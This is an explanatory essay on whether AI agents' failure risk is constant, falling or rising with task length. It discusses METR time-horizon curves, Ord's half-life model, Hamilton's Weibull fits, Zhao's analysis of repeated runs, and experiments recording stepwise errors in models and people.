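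#### A second test on mathematical puzzles

A constant hazard fits the data better on Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 of its problems. They measured each problem's length as the geometric mean of its five fastest human solution times. For each system, they sorted the problems into six groups by length and plotted the logarithm of the success rate against length. If the hazard is constant, the points should lie on a straight line that starts at 100% success at zero length.

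People and agents mostly do fail at a constant rate. R², which is 1 when every point is on the fitted line, had a median of 0.92 across 22 configurations (each is a model with a particular setting for how long it reasons, or with extra software around it). For GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, it was 0.994. The worst fits were GPT-5.1 at 0.47, GPT-5 at 0.65 and Grok 4 at 0.70, and Holmes and Schmitt have no clear explanation for why these differ from closely related models. When they did not fix the line's starting point, its median was 106%, close to the 100% that a constant failure rate requires.

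They also fitted METR's curve to the same attempts. The three strongest models had 50% horizons of 4.3, 3.4 and 2.6 hours, and 80% horizons between 1 and 1.35 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was therefore somewhere between 0.23 and 0.53 for each model, a range that includes Ord's 0.32.

This support is weaker than it looks from the R² of 0.92. A line through six averaged points usually fits well, and Holmes and Schmitt dropped any group in which a system solved nothing, which removes the evidence of the sharpest declines. They did not fit a Weibull curve, so we don't know whether a κ somewhat below or above 1 would have fit better. They also point out that a Project Euler problem usually depends on finding one mathematical insight, after which little work remains, so Ord's chain of steps is not a natural description of it.

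### People decline more slowly than a half-life predicts

Ord noticed that METR's human data do not fit a constant hazard rate. The people METR tested succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks. Ord writes that at a constant hazard rate their success rate would be 25% at 3 hours, 12.5% at 6 hours and 6.25% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20% at 12 hours.

Ord's arithmetic understates his case because, under a constant hazard, success halves with every additional 1.5 hours, not with every doubling of length. By his own rule that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, 25% at 3 hours becomes 6.25% at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12 hours. The baseliners' success rate was at least 50 times that 12-hour figure.

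A shortage of long tasks can't explain such a large gap. If the true success rate were 0.4%, 20 attempts at 12-hour tasks would have less than an 8% chance of even one success. But the estimated human success rate at 12 hours may be too high, because METR's curve leaves out tasks that nobody timed.

Ord offers two explanations for the gentle decline in people's success rates. People may be better than agents at correcting a subtask that went wrong earlier, which he thinks would point to an important weakness in current AI. Or the decline may come from averaging the results of people of different ability, because a mixture of exponential curves falls more slowly than any single exponential. He adds that differences between tasks could have the same effect on the agents' curves.

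### Hamilton's Weibull fits

In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton ran the kind of analysis Ord had asked for. Hamilton (2026) starts from Peto's paradox, a puzzle in cancer research. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, but it doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better ways to correct errors. Hamilton wondered whether larger AI models might likewise become more robust on longer tasks.

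He fitted METR's log-logistic curve and a Weibull curve to METR's data on each model and on people. Besides its shape κ, the Weibull curve has a scale λ, which stretches or shrinks it along the time axis.

Every model had a κ below 1. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, while people had a value of about 0.37. So as tasks get longer, agents' success rates fall more gently than they would at a constant failure rate, and people's fall much more gently.

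METR's own curve shows a gap of similar size. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope for agents of about 0.6 per doubling of task length, and the essay on human horizons gives 0.38 for people. The agents' slope is about 1.6 times the human one, the same ratio as between κ values of 0.6 and 0.37, so the gap doesn't depend on the choice of curve. But both comparisons use the same baseliners, so their agreement doesn't make the human data any better.

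Hamilton found no link between κ and model size, though he seems to use accuracy as a stand-in for size, since his chart plots κ against accuracy. Stronger models had a better λ, which stretched their whole curve towards longer tasks, but its shape did not become more like the curve for people. He warns that the estimates for weaker models rest on very little data, because those models fail almost everything except the shortest tasks.

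METR's records of progress point the same way. In 2025, the 50% horizon was doubling every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. In the web edition of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord argues that all horizons can grow by the same factor only if the hazard falls by that factor at every length. Ord applies this to curves of any shape, but it is exact only for a constant hazard. On a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6, doubling every horizon cuts the hazard by a factor of only about 1.5. That factor is still the same at every length, so equal growth in all horizons would mean that developers have made agents fail less often without changing how the risk at long lengths compares with the risk at short ones.

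Hamilton interprets the human κ as a sign that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that a curve like Hamilton's can't support this claim about what happens during a task.

#### How well do the curves fit?

Hamilton compared the Weibull and log-logistic curves using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The Weibull did better for seven models and the log-logistic for seven. A joint analysis of all the models slightly favoured the log-logistic. METR tested how well each curve predicts results on task families left out of the fit, and also found little difference between the two.

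Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. If they are right, the constant-hazard, Weibull and METR curves are all too steep over this range. For an agent with a 15-minute horizon, a constant hazard predicts that success will fall from 91% on 2-minute tasks to 25% on 30-minute tasks. A Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 predicts a fall from 81% to 35%, and METR's curve predicts a fall from 85% to 36%.

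A single κ therefore averages over parts of the curve with quite different slopes. This matters most for models whose horizons were a few minutes long, and less for recent models.

### Ord changes his mind

Hamilton's results persuaded Ord to give up the half-life model. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. He didn't rely on the Weibull curve's better fit, because the exponential is a special case of the Weibull, so the Weibull can never fit worse.

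The 14 low values of κ are weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because METR tested all the models on largely the same tasks with the same human times. Anything that flattens one model's curve will tend to flatten the others. Random error in the human times is one such cause. By the same rough calculation as in the previous section, that error could make a true κ of 0.67 look like 0.6, and a model with a measured κ of 0.9 could have a true κ above 1. METR's practice of leaving out failed human attempts probably has the opposite effect, making the measured κ too high. So the case against a constant hazard is fairly strong for models with a κ near 0.6 and weak for those near 0.9.

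#### The puzzle of Claude Opus 4.5

Opus 4.5 surprised Ord. It had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, a combination that a low κ would produce. Before METR released the data, Ord was therefore quite sure that the model's κ would be more human-like. When Hamilton added Opus 4.5 in February, its κ was similar to other agents' and its λ was similar to people's.

Ord estimates κ at around 0.6 for agents, which implies a 50% horizon 6.6 times as long as the 80% horizon. METR's published ratio for Opus 4.5 was 10.6. He suspects that the data on any single model are too noisy to explain the difference.

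METR's later work suggests two more reasons. One is the unintended penalty on steep slopes, which METR removed a month after Ord's post. The penalty raised strong models' 50% horizons and lowered their 80% horizons, the pattern that had puzzled Ord.

The other is Barry's finding that failures on very easy tasks distort METR's curve in the same direction. The Weibull curve predicts more of these failures, so its shape changes less to fit them. A commenter in the discussion of the 444-billion-minute horizon also suspected that Opus 4.5's result came from surprisingly poor performance on some tasks well below its horizon. If so, the model's two METR horizons make its success appear to decline more gently than it does, and Hamilton's ordinary κ is closer to the truth.

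### A gentler decline means more failures on short tasks

It is tempting to read a low κ as a sign of reliability, since people have the lowest. But κ describes only the shape of the curve. Suppose three workers all have a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, the figure for METR's baseliners. One has the human κ of 0.37, another has a κ of 0.6, like many agents, and the last has a constant hazard. The Weibull formula gives their success at any length:

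S(t) = 2^(−(t/98)^κ)

For a 12-hour task (t = 720 minutes), t/98 is 7.35. Raising that to the power 0.37 gives 2.09, so the success rate is 2^(−2.09), or 23%. With a constant hazard, it would be 2^(−7.35), or 0.6%.

| Human time of task | κ = 0.37 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 88% | 96% | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 74% | 84% | 93% |
| 30 minutes | 64% | 71% | 81% |
| 98 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
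| 3 hours | 42% | 37% | 28% |
| 12 hours | 23% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 40 hours | 10% | 0.9% | almost 0% |

The worker with the human κ does best on tasks longer than 98 minutes and worst on shorter ones. Out of 100 ten-minute tasks, it fails 26, while the worker with the agent κ fails 16 and the constant-hazard worker fails 7.

An employer who hands out ten-minute tasks all day would do better with a constant hazard, and one who hands out week-long tasks and can tolerate nine failures for each success would do better with the human shape. Few employers would accept either failure rate at 40 hours. Raising the horizon of any of the three would help at every length, whereas lowering κ would help only with long tasks.

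The same trade-off is relevant to METR's baseliners. If the payment scheme led people to abandon tasks of all lengths, it would lower their success rate on short tasks and make the fitted curve look gentler. A κ of 0.37 could then result partly from careless failures on easy tasks, as well as from persistence on hard ones.

### Other reasons why longer tasks fail more often

Ord's chain of steps is only one possible reason why success falls with length, and the alternatives don't all predict a constant hazard.

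Developers can produce short training tasks more easily than long ones, and can run many more of them with the same amount of computing. Agents may do worse on long tasks because they have practised them less. This would explain why agents are worse at long tasks, but not what goes wrong when they attempt one.

Long tasks tend to require more judgment. A one-minute programming job might be a ten-line function that either works or doesn't, while a day's work involves design choices that are hard to specify in advance. Kwa and colleagues found that agents do worse on messy tasks, which supports this explanation. If it is right, length matters because longer tasks tend to be vaguer, and an agent could fail a vague ten-minute task just as easily.

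Long tasks may also need narrower expertise. Many of METR's longest tasks are specialised problems in cryptography or machine learning. A contractor who has never studied cryptography is likely to fail a cryptographic problem however many hours she has, and so is an agent that lacks the necessary knowledge. Missing expertise probably explains more of the human failures than the agents' failures, since current models know a great deal about both fields. Ord's model doesn't describe failures of this kind, because they don't build up step by step.

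An agent on a long task also works from a growing record of its own output, which may look less and less like its training data. Once that record contains mistakes, the model may continue in the same way and make more of them. This would make each hour riskier than the one before and, on its own, would produce a κ above 1. Hamilton's fits show no sign of this, though variation between tasks could be masking it.

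Finally, long tasks require planning. To get the best result from eight hours of machine-learning experiments, a person or agent has to decide how to divide time and computing power between ideas, and when to drop an idea that isn't working. Agents are poor at judging how long things take them, and they often persist with an approach that has failed. This seems to be what happened to o1 on PaperBench, where its scores mostly stopped rising after the first hour.

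Random mistakes at each step surely cause some failures, in people as well as agents. But a single error rate can't explain why METR's time horizons are much shorter for visual computer work than for software. Each kind of work would need its own half-life, which the half-life model can't predict.

### The curves disagree about 99% reliability

Much useful work needs a success rate far above 50% or 80%, and the choice of curve matters most at these higher rates. If the hazard is constant, the 90% horizon is about 1/7 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. Ord calculated in 2025 that, if horizons kept doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

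The log-logistic and Weibull curves both give shorter horizons than this. The table uses the same three curves as the opening section and an agent with a 60-minute horizon, so the log-logistic and Weibull curves match exactly at 80%.

| Success required | Exponential | Log-logistic (β = 0.86) | Weibull (κ = 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 minutes | 4.7 minutes | 4.1 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 17 seconds | 9 seconds |
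| 99.9% | 5 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

The gap between the log-logistic and Weibull curves is much wider when analysts fit each one separately, because the two then don't have to agree at 80%. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is 20 times shorter than the log-logistic's. Hamilton reports a factor of 10 at what is presumably 99% (his text prints 99.9% twice) and a factor of 100 at 99.9%. The curves also differ on long tasks. For a 40-hour task, the log-logistic in the table gives the agent a 4% chance of success, and the Weibull gives it about one in 10,000.

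Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, and Hamilton finds it the more natural explanation of how agents fail. Both accept that the data don't favour it. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves where failures are as rare as one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. An easier test would use tasks of about 17 seconds, where the log-logistic curve in the table predicts 99% success and the Weibull 98.4%. Even that would take more than 2,000 independent tasks, and METR has 66 that last less than a minute. The 80% horizon may be uncertain in the same way. According to the discussion around *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, it depends largely on the analyst's prior assumptions.

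Even 2,000 tasks might not settle what people want to know. If an agent has an hour-long horizon, its 99% horizon is measured on questions that take a person a few seconds, which have little in common with running software for a client. Hamilton similarly points out that results on very short tasks may not carry over to long ones.

METR has also observed that models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. Barry tried a curve that caps the success rate at 99.5%, prompted by research suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. This curve predicted unseen results about as well as METR's standard curve. If agents do have such a ceiling, they have no 99.9% horizon, because no task is short enough for them to succeed 99.9% of the time.

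## Can a success curve show how the risk of failure changes during a task?

When Ord gave up the half-life model in February 2026, he concluded from the low κ values that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". That claim is about single tasks, but a success curve compares different tasks. The average of many tasks can have a falling hazard even if the hazard doesn't fall within any of them.

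### How averaging produces a falling hazard

Suppose an agent faces two kinds of task in equal numbers. It handles one kind badly, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and the other well, with a half-life of 10 hours. Every task has a constant hazard. The agent's overall success rate is the average of the two exponential curves:

S(t) = ½ · 2^(−t/20) + ½ · 2^(−t/600), with t in minutes

Hard one-hour tasks last three half-lives, so the agent completes 12.5% of them. Easy ones last a tenth of a half-life, so it completes 93%. Overall, the agent completes 53% of one-hour tasks.

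| Task length | Hard kind | Easy kind | Overall success | Overall hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 50% | 98% | 74% | 0.75 |
| 1 hour | 12.5% | 93% | 53% | 0.31 |
| 2 hours | 1.6% | 87% | 44% | 0.10 |
| 4 hours | 0.02% | 76% | 38% | 0.07 |
| 10 hours | almost 0% | 50% | 25% | 0.07 |

Overall success falls to 50% at about 73 minutes and to 25% at 10 hours. Anyone who saw only that column would conclude that the agent's risk of failure falls as it works. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and ten-hour points has a κ of 0.34, slightly lower than the human figure of 0.37.

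The overall hazard falls because hard tasks make up a smaller share of the agent's successes as tasks get longer. They account for 12% of the one-hour tasks it completes but almost none of the four-hour tasks it completes, so the overall hazard at four hours is about the same as the hazard for easy tasks.

Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, illustrate this effect with released prisoners, who are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been free. Each prisoner may be gradually reforming, but the same decline appears if there are two groups whose risks never change. If 80% of the prisoners have a constant hazard of 0.06 and the rest have one of 0.01, the overall hazard among those still free starts at 0.05 and falls towards 0.01, because the high-risk prisoners return to prison sooner.

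Ord (2023) worked out a more general version in *The Lindy Effect*, before he wrote about AI agents. If constant hazards are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the average hazard at long times approaches 1/t, whatever the maximum is. The average hazard still falls in the long run if each individual hazard rises as a power of time. The effect disappears if the individual hazards grow exponentially, and it fades if none of them is close to zero. It fades in the table above, where the overall hazard stops falling once it reaches the hazard of the easy tasks.

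In 2025, Ord raised this possibility for METR's human curve and, in a footnote, for the agents' curves. The table applies to both, but for the human curve its two kinds of task stand for two kinds of contractor, one of which knows the relevant tools. Ord doesn't return to this point in his February 2026 post.

The difference matters when deciding how to divide up work. If risk really falls during a task, splitting an eight-hour job into eight pieces would put the agent through the riskiest part, the beginning, eight times. If the hazard is constant within each task, splitting the job doesn't change the chance of success. The agent in the table completes 29% of eight-hour jobs, whether it does them in one go or in eight one-hour pieces with no checks in between, because all eight pieces share the difficulty of the job they came from.

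### What a curve can rule out

Zhao works out exactly how much a success curve reveals about single tasks. In Zhao's model, an agent completes a task of length t with probability:

p = exp(−Z · (t/s)^k)

Z is the task's difficulty for the agent, s sets the time scale, and k is the within-task shape. Z can vary between tasks in any way, provided long tasks don't systematically have a higher or lower Z than short ones. If every task had the same Z, the success curve would be a Weibull curve with κ equal to k. Differences in Z between tasks flatten the averaged curve, which makes κ lower than k.

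Averaging in this model can flatten a curve but never steepen it, so k must be at least as large as κ. Zhao also shows that, given a suitable spread of difficulties, every value of k from κ upwards can produce exactly the same curve. An agent with a κ of 0.6 could therefore have a k of 0.6 (risk falls during a task), 1 (risk is constant) or 3 (risk rises steeply). More data of the same kind could not distinguish these cases, because the success rate at every length is the same in all three. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard (k = 1) and widely varying difficulty, the usual Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53.

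The same bound applies to the slope β of METR's log-logistic curve. When β is above 1, the hazard rises at first and then falls. A mixture of constant hazards can't produce this pattern, because its hazard never rises, so some tasks must have a rising hazard. Vaupel and Yashin describe a similar pattern in divorce, where the rate rises in the early years of marriage and later falls. They show that this could happen without any marriage going through a dangerous period, if a few couples never divorce and the risk for everyone else rises every year.

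Zhao's quick check for this is whether the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, which means β is above 1. With METR's original figures of 15 and 59 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly at this threshold. Zhao's estimates of β are above 1 for 15 of 32 models in TH1.0 but for only one of 20 in TH1.1, and Zhao gives no error ranges. Falling, constant and rising risk are therefore all still possible for most recent agents.

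### What two runs of the same task add

Agents have an advantage over released prisoners, which is that researchers can run them on the same task again and again. If a task's success probability is p, two independent runs both succeed with probability p². In Zhao's formula, squaring p doubles the exponent, as if the agent had faced twice as much accumulated risk. A single run faces twice as much risk when the task is 2^(1/k) times as long. Therefore:

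Pr(two runs both succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) · t)

The chance of succeeding twice in a row at a one-hour task equals the chance of succeeding once at a longer task, and k determines how much longer. The longer task lasts two hours if the hazard is constant and 85 minutes if k is 2. Comparing the curve for one success with the curve for two successes therefore gives an estimate of k.

The next table uses an agent with a 60-minute horizon, meaning it completes half of its one-hour tasks, and a β of 0.86. The last row is a limiting case in which the agent always succeeds at some of the tasks and always fails at the others.

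| Within-task shape k | Risk during the task | Both runs of a one-hour task succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | Falls slightly | 33% |
| 1 | Constant | 36% |
| 2 | Rises | 43% |
| Extremely large | Jumps from almost none to near-certain failure | 50% |

More agreement between runs of the same task is evidence that the risk of failure rises during the task. Agreement shows that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, and the more they differ, the more averaging flattens the success curve. The curve for each single task must therefore be much steeper than the average one, and a steep enough curve means that risk rises.

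The differences in the table are small. Distinguishing 36% from 43% takes several hundred independent tasks of about the same length, but METR has 228 tasks of all lengths. Zhao can estimate k for a single model only by pooling all its tasks and assuming they all have the same k.

Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, every run had the same result, compared with an expected rate of about 60%. The expected rate is that high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given AI. On a task where an AI has an even chance of success, six independent runs would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. Because of the extra agreement, Nguyen and Fithian give less weight to tasks with many runs, since a sixth identical result adds little. They don't use it to study what happens during a task.

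Zhao also cites a preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. The ordinary 50% horizon was about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. With a constant hazard it would be four times as long, and in Zhao's model the measured ratio corresponds to a k of about 1.6. The preprint uses the same METR data as Zhao, so it is a check on Zhao's method but not on the data.

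### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao estimated k for 33 models in TH1.0 and 20 in TH1.1, with a 95% interval for each, and repeated the analysis with different weights and selections of tasks. No model's whole interval lay below 1 in any of the main analyses, so none showed clear signs of risk falling during a task. But many of the intervals are wide, and Zhao describes the result as a failure to detect falling risk, not as evidence against it.

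The more surprising result is for the strongest models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. TH1.0 includes five of them. Runs that start at about the same time might agree because of a shared fault, such as a server problem, so Zhao also compared only runs from batches at least an hour apart. The table shows those results converted to k.

| Model in TH1.0 | Estimate of k | 95% interval |
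|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.7 | 1.3 to 5.1 |
| o3 | 2.6 | 1.3 to 5.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.3 | 1.9 to 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 to 6.2 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4.1 | 1.6 to 33 |

All five intervals are entirely above 1, which is the opposite of what the κ values suggested. Each interval accounts for chance variation in only one model's results, and Zhao does not correct for multiple comparisons. The five models also attempted largely the same tasks, so their results are not independent evidence.

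In TH1.1, the result depends on how METR obtained the task lengths. When Zhao used all the tasks and all pairs of runs, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals above 1. None of the ten did when Zhao used only the tasks whose human times METR had measured, and none of the six models with enough data did when Zhao used only the tasks whose times an expert had estimated. Zhao could compare different batches for only five of the ten models, and three of those had intervals above 1.

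Each subset has fewer tasks, so its intervals are wider, but the estimates also changed. Across all 20 models, the median k was about 1.5 with every task, 1.3 with measured times and 1.0 with estimated times (for the 13 models that had enough of them). The median for all tasks is higher than for either subset, which suggests that part of the apparent rise comes from pooling two groups of tasks with different curves. This isn't proof, because the sets of models differ. Zhao names errors in task lengths and the mix of tasks as possible explanations but has not established either.

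TH1.0 holds up better, but with measured times only, just three of its five strongest models had intervals above 1. All five did in the comparison between batches, though Zhao did not repeat that comparison with measured times only.

### What the estimates assume

Zhao's method assumes that runs of the same task are independent once the task's difficulty is accounted for. A fault that lasted across batches would make the outcomes of those runs agree more often, which the method would count as differences between tasks, raising its estimate of k. Zhao's test for extra agreement within batches is weak and would usually miss a correlation of 0.1. A correlation that small wouldn't matter much, because only a correlation of at least 0.26 would change the estimate for any of the strongest models to a constant hazard.

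Reading the hazard from the curve also assumes that METR chose which tasks to rerun without regard to how the agents were doing. If it had rerun the tasks that agents found hardest, a constant hazard could have looked like a falling one. Ordinary errors in the recorded human times can also make a constant hazard look like a falling one. When Zhao adjusted for the amount of error that Alexander Barry estimated for METR, the median k of the strongest models in TH1.1 rose from 1.9 to 2.3. If Zhao is right about the direction of this effect, such errors hide rising risk and don't create it.

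The estimates of k also depend on the success curve being log-logistic. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is evidence against this shape for older models, but much weaker evidence against it for the strongest agents, which have the clearest results. If the curve is log-logistic, the evidence against constant or falling risk doesn't depend on the Weibull formula for single tasks, so the risk could rise in a way that formula doesn't describe.

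The last assumption is the hardest to accept. To interpret k as a change in the risk of failure during a task, we have to treat a four-hour task as the first half of an eight-hour task. METR never ran the same task at two lengths, so we can't test this assumption with its data.

#### Two explanations for a k above 1

If that assumption holds, a k above 1 means that the risk of failure rises as the agent works. For example, mistakes might compound as the agent builds on an early error or fills its record with failed attempts.

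Longer tasks may be harder per hour from the start. Suppose the hazard is constant during each task but proportional to the task's length, so it is twice as high throughout an eight-hour task as throughout a four-hour one. Accumulated risk then grows with the square of task length, and Zhao's method gives a k of 2 even though the risk of failure never rises during a task. This is quite plausible for METR's suite, since its longest tasks often need specialised knowledge. An agent that lacks the key technique will fail such a task on every run.

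METR's data are consistent with both explanations. To choose between them, researchers would need to run agents on the same task at several lengths.

#### How much weight the paper can bear

Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. According to the paper, AI assistants, mainly Anthropic's Claude, derived much of the mathematics, wrote and checked the code, and drafted the text. Zhao chose the main direction of the work, reports personally checking the proofs and results, and has published the code.

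The paper's claim that a success curve can't reveal falling risk follows from results that statisticians have known for decades, and the two half-lives example is enough to show it. The formula for two runs takes one line to prove. The estimates of k deserve less trust because they are new and depend on unreviewed code and on assumptions that Zhao says the data can't verify. They are a good reason to doubt that risk falls during a task, but not yet to believe that it rises.

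### Why the human curve can't be separated in this way

Zhao analyses only agents, but the bound on k applies to METR's contractors too. The contractors' κ of 0.37 means that their k is at least 0.37, so their risk of failure could fall, stay constant or rise during a task. Agents can attempt a task again from scratch, but a person who has spent six hours on it can't, because they remember what worked.

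METR's several human attempts at each task don't solve this problem, because they come from different people. Suppose half of contractors' attempts at a task succeed. The table compares two possible reasons.

| | Every contractor has a 50% chance | Half always succeed and half always fail |
|---|---|---|
| One contractor succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Two different contractors both succeed | 25% | 25% |
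| The same contractor succeeds on two fresh attempts | 25% | 50% |

METR can observe only the first two rows, where the numbers are identical. Hiring a hundred contractors for the task wouldn't change that. Agreement between different people shows whether some tasks are harder than others for people in general, so METR could remove the effect of averaging over those differences in difficulty. Each contractor attempted about four tasks, so METR might also be able to estimate, very roughly, which contractors were better overall.

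The match between a person and a task would still vary. For example, one contractor might know cryptography but have never trained a model, while another has the opposite background. METR lists missing expertise among the reasons its contractors failed, so this match probably matters a lot. If each person attempts each task only once, researchers can't tell whether a contractor who failed was bound to fail or was unlucky. They could instead give people pairs of very similar tasks, but practice on the first would help with the second.

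The same problem affects the comparison between people and agents. An agent's curve averages over tasks, while the human curve averages over both tasks and people, so the human curve should be flatter even if each person's risk changes during a task in the same way as an agent's. Suppose everyone has a constant hazard, and differences between tasks flatten the curve to a κ of 0.6, as for many agents. Differences between people would then have to reduce κ by about another 38% to give the human curve's 0.37. Ability varied among METR's contractors, but nobody has measured whether it varied by that much. People may well be better than agents at catching their own mistakes during a long task, as Ord suggested in 2025, but the shape of METR's human curve is not evidence for it.

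## What do experiments that record errors during a task show?

Researchers can see whether the risk of error rises or falls during a task by recording errors at each step of one kind of task. They have done this with language models on repetitive exercises and with people watching a panel of lights. Studies of nuclear control rooms time people's correct responses, not their errors.

### Errors in a running sum

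*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to the running total and reports the result. Longer tasks repeat the same steps more times, so the design largely avoids the differences in difficulty between tasks that blur METR's curves.

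The runs were scored in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far, which is a survival curve for the first error. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest addition is correct, even if the total was already wrong. Only task accuracy gives a hazard in the usual sense, because a hazard is the rate of failure among runs that have not yet failed.

Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families attempted the task without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Qwen3-32B's risk of a first error must have averaged at least 4.5% per turn over those 15 turns, so it almost certainly rose after the first turn.

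Part of the rise may occur because the arithmetic gets a little harder on later turns, even for a model that has not deteriorated. On the first turn, the model only adds a number to zero. After 100 turns, the total is typically several hundred above or below zero, so each addition involves more digits.

#### Do mistakes cause more mistakes?

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. The cause could be the length of the record of previous turns or the models' own mistakes in it. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' previous answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

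With an entirely correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy somewhat. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. But the accuracy of every model that answered without reasoning fell as the share of wrong answers in its history rose, and the larger models were no less affected. Asking the models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, while removing earlier turns from the history reduced it.

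Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every previous answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards for success, makes it less likely to continue patterns in its input.

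This effect matters in work where an agent can make a mistake and carry on, which includes most programming. It can't explain why success falls with length if a single mistake ruins the task, because there are no earlier errors to affect when the first one occurs. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors also harmed agents' performance on three more realistic benchmarks, covering household tasks in a text-based world, general research questions and online shopping.

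In a separate test, each model had to add up many numbers in a single reply. The table shows the longest sum that each reasoning model got right at least 80% of the time, and the error rate per step this would imply if all steps were equally likely to go wrong.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied rate of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in about 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in about 1,900 |
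| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in about 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in about 540 |

The last column is only a conversion. Accuracy at a single length cannot show whether the risk of error was constant, and Sinha and colleagues note that a model could in theory split such a sum into parts instead of working through it in order.

### Repeating one operation

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, varied the length of three other mechanical tasks: replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, adding two long numbers, and multiplying strings of Pauli operators while keeping track of one overall factor. Pauli operators are objects from quantum mechanics that follow a short multiplication table. The five models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not use a calculator or run code.

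At each length, the models usually attempted 100 problems, and an answer counted as correct only if every symbol was right. Hou and colleagues rejected a constant risk per symbol for all 19 combinations of model and task, because success fell faster than the exponential curve allows. They describe the decline with the formula:

S(N) = exp(−ε · N · α^(N−1))

N is the number of steps, ε is the error rate when there is only one step, and α is the factor by which the per-step error rate grows with each extra step. When α is 1, the formula is the ordinary exponential. Their estimates of α run from 1.003 to 1.10, and even values this close to 1 have large effects over many steps. If ε is 0.1% and α is 1.03, the formula gives a success rate of 81% on 50-step problems. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length to 100 steps would square that rate, giving 65%, but the formula gives 15%.

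A "stretched exponential" fit 14 of the 19 curves best, ahead of their own formula. This is another name for the Weibull curve used throughout the debate about METR's data. Its shape parameter must be above 1 here, since success falls faster than an exponential, whereas Hamilton found values below 1 for every agent and for people. One likely reason is that all problems of a given length in these experiments are about equally hard, so there is little variation between tasks to flatten the curve.

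Hou and colleagues conclude that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. Their results are also consistent with longer problems being more error-prone at every step, including the first, as METR's longer tasks may be. For example, a model may be more likely to lose its place in a string of 200 letters than in one of 20, even at the third letter. Scoring each position separately could distinguish these explanations. If accumulating errors are the cause, the beginning of a long answer should be as accurate as the beginning of a short one. The models also answered ten problems in each reply, so at a length of 100 each reply had to contain about 1,000 letters.

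Repetition itself can cause errors. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested three leading models on copying 1,000-token inputs. Each input repeated a block of 4 to 10 tokens, with some tokens changed at random. The models copied less accurately when more of the repetitions were intact. Length can't explain the difference, since every input was equally long. Repetitive text is hard to copy partly because many places in it look alike, which is rarely true of a programmer's work. An agent that can run code would also use a few lines of it to shift letters or add numbers, so a sharp drop in accuracy on these tasks is weak evidence of how it would do on a day of debugging.

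### How long until a person makes a mistake?

*Quantifying Human Performance for Reliability Analysis of Systems* (Askren and Regulinski, 1969) applied the mathematics of equipment failure to people. Its formula for the probability that a person works without error until time t is the survival function that analysts now use for AI agents, with an error rate in place of the hazard rate.

The test used 51 students and US Air Force personnel, who watched a ring of 20 lights for 30 minutes. The lights flashed in turn, about one per second. Occasionally one failed to light, and the person had to press a switch. Missing a failed light and pressing the switch when none had failed both counted as errors. Everyone practiced for two minutes beforehand to reduce mistakes from unfamiliarity.

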